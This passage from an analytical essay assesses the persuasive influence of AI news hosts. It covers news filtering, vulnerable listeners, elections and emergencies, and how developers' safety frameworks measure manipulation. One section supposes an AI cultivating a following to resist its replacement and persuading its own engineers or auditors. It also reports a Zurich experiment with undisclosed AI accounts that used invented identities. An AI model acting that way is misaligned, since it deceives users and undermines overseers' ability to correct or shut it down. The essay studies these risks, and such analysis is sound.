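That owner would not need to argue for a position to influence audiences. Based on estimates from German elections, ten extra stories about an issue might raise the share of listeners who call it the country's most important problem by 2 to 5 percentage points. If half of all voters listened, that would be 1 to 2.5 points across the electorate. Leaving out inconvenient facts could also change beliefs, as it seems to have done for the Fox News viewers who learned from CNN what they had been missing.

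The tendency of new beliefs to fade protects people less against filtering than against a single argument. The Fox viewers' new beliefs receded when they stopped watching CNN, but a service that people use every day keeps filtering what they see. Fact-checkers would miss this filtering. A before-and-after survey might miss it too, because researchers would struggle to find a similar group of people who didn't use such a popular service.

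A host's choice of stories has limited influence, however, because listeners will notice rising prices when they shop even if the host ignores the subject, and most people hear some news from elsewhere. Story selection should have the most influence on distant or technical subjects that listeners can't check for themselves. Selection is also easier to audit in an AI host than in a human newsroom, at least for someone with access to the system. An auditor could give the host the same day's news many times and record which stories it drops.

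### A few badly affected listeners

The population model is unsuitable for judging harm to individuals. If a host had a million regular listeners, and one in a thousand became so attached that the host could talk them out of medical treatment or into giving away their savings, 1,000 people would be in danger. Even if their beliefs moved by 50 points, the audience average would move by only 0.05 points, too little for any survey to detect.

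The evidence for this threat is thin but worrying. In the four-week British trial, people kept wanting the AI's company even as they enjoyed it less, although warmth increased their reliance on it only slightly. Few experiments have lasted long enough to study people who turn to AI for support every day. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust and form parasocial relationships with them.

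A company could cause this sort of harm without influencing public opinion at all. The harm is closer to that of an unsafe product than to that of propaganda, and the sensible measure is the number of people seriously harmed. An operator could look for warning signs that an average would hide, such as listeners who contact the host dozens of times a day or ask it to make major decisions for them.

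### Close elections and emergencies

A small effect can decide a close election. Suppose the 45,000 people persuaded in the first example are spread evenly across the country's voters, and one state has 3% of those voters. About 1,350 of the people persuaded live there. If they all switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 2,700 votes, about five times the margin in Florida in 2000.

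This threat is greater just before an election, because an effect doesn't need to last if people vote the next day. The relevant figure for an AI conversation is then closer to the 12.9 points measured immediately than to the 1.9 points that remained months later. A host could save its best material for the final week, when opponents would also have less time to answer a false claim.

But if 2,700 votes can decide an election, so can almost anything else, including rain or a badly designed ballot paper. The operator can't know in advance which state will be that close, and rival campaigns will be working hardest in those states. Tipping a few elections by luck is a much weaker power than choosing who wins, and the midterm results contain no evidence of a reliable way to choose the winner.

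In an emergency, people may have no settled opinion and need to act within hours. Both conditions make it easier for a host to influence them, as Coughlin and RTLM showed in much worse circumstances than most countries face. A host that told people to ignore an evacuation order could cause deaths with one broadcast, even if nobody believed it a week later. The danger is greatest where listeners already rely on the host for news and cannot quickly check it.

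### An AI that builds a following for its own ends

The threats described so far come from accidents or from people and companies with a purpose. An AI could also cultivate an audience for goals its developers never intended, for example by persuading listeners to oppose its replacement. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a related danger, that an AI with the wrong objectives could influence important decisions, including the judgements of the people who audit it.

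No AI host is known to have done this. The closest case is Andon Labs' radio stations, which took up political causes and odd habits that nobody had requested. But the stations drifted into activism rather than pursuing a plan, and they attracted hardly any sponsorship. An AI pursuing influence would have to compete for scarce attention like everyone else, and its operator could read its scripts and switch it off.

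Persuading a few people with power over the AI would be more efficient than persuading the public. A dozen engineers already talk to the system every day, so reaching them takes no extra effort. A popular host's audience might still give it some protection, even if the host never planned for this, because a company would hesitate to shut down a persona that a million people loved, whatever it had started saying.

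### If AI becomes far more persuasive

AI already persuades better than skilled humans in typed conversation, but it is unclear whether it will also surpass them at broader forms of influence. Linch describes four levels of persuasive ability: an average person, an average professional, the best humans (such as top comedians and diplomats), and superhuman. Using a broad definition of persuasion that includes inventing ideologies, Linch places current AI between the first two levels.

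There is good reason to expect chatbots to become more persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments, they were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. The models tested that August in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* raised support for the immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. On the minimum wage, the models raised support by 13.6 points and the video by 5.9, although the video figure was adapted from the earlier study.

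Experiments may also underestimate what models can do. Linch points out that when OpenAI paid people to rate arguments by GPT-4o, the model placed at about the 78th percentile of human writers on the Reddit forum r/changemyview. The AI accounts that the Zurich researchers secretly ran on the forum itself reached the 98th. Those accounts could invent sympathetic identities, which most researchers would not allow but a dishonest operator would. The two percentiles measure different things, though, since the first is based on ratings of quality and the second on how often people said they had changed their minds.

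Some of the recent gains in persuasion may come from longer answers. The chatbots in Chen and colleagues' second 2025 experiment wrote a median of 281 words per conversation, and those in the August experiment wrote 614. This fits the finding that AI lost its lead over debaters when researchers limited the length and speed of its answers. A host can't keep doubling its words per minute, so it would benefit less from this trend than a chatbot. There is also no single reliable way to make models more persuasive. Telling them to rely on information helped some slightly but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

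Even a large gain in persuasive skill would leave audience size, the model's other term, unchanged. The host in the first example would change 135,000 minds if it became three times as persuasive, still far fewer than the dull service with half the country as its audience. The same host would change 900,000 minds if it reached 20% of voters, without becoming any more persuasive. The development to watch for is therefore an AI host that wins a large audience without much human help. None has done so yet, but the persuasion experiments did not test whether one could, so they do not rule it out.

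### What safety documents measure

AI developers publish frameworks describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its version, the Preparedness Framework. It said it would instead handle persuasion risks through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

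Fortune (2025) quoted one critic who thought this was a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher at another organisation found it reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help making a biological weapon. Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI's earlier assessment of its o1 model relied mainly on how persuasive people thought its messages were, which is a poor guide to whether messages change minds.

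OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements, now covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It sets out three levels of risk for cyberattacks, for biological and similar weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

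Monitoring makes sense for a risk that depends on reach, since nobody can measure a host's audience before it has one. But OpenAI can more easily see what its models write than who hears it on another company's station, and neither shows whether listeners changed their minds. The framework's examples of severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, are also a poor fit for a slow change in public opinion.

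Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) goes further and defines a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions, in a way likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory. It also argues against very costly security measures for such models, partly because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. This argument is reasonable for a stolen model used for propaganda, but slow harm is also harder to notice, as the filtering of news shows.

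Under the framework, reach matters only after a model has crossed the threshold, when the company may take into account that a small private release is less dangerous than a large public one. A model that never crosses the threshold counts as an acceptable risk in this category, however many people it reaches. Yet the service that changed 750,000 minds did so with an effect that few people would call substantial. The threshold also belongs to the framework's misuse section, so it doesn't directly address an AI that builds a following for its own ends. A separate section on misalignment covers stealth and awareness of being tested, but sets no level for manipulation.

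DeepMind's published tests, by Akbulut and colleagues, measure beliefs and behaviour straight after one conversation, with no follow-up to see whether changes last. Unlike most persuasion studies, they also measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether it does so without instructions. How often Gemini 3 Pro, the model tested, used these tactics did not consistently predict its success at changing people's beliefs and behaviour, so counting the manipulative phrases in a host's scripts would be a poor way to estimate its influence. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, warns that the laboratory results may not predict behaviour in the real world, and says that DeepMind will study audio, video and AI agents next. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses the model's capacity for harmful manipulation.

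Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The ban might well cover a host that talked a lonely listener out of treatment, but probably not one that gave half a country a slightly lopsided selection of true stories, because no individual listener would suffer much.

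None of these tests measures both how many people an AI reaches and how long its effects last. Duration would be easier to add, because developers already recruit thousands of participants and could bring the same people back for several sessions, then survey them again months later. Reach depends on the product, so the operator of a host can measure it better than the company that trained the model. An operator knows how many people listen and for how long, and could run randomised tests on its own audience.
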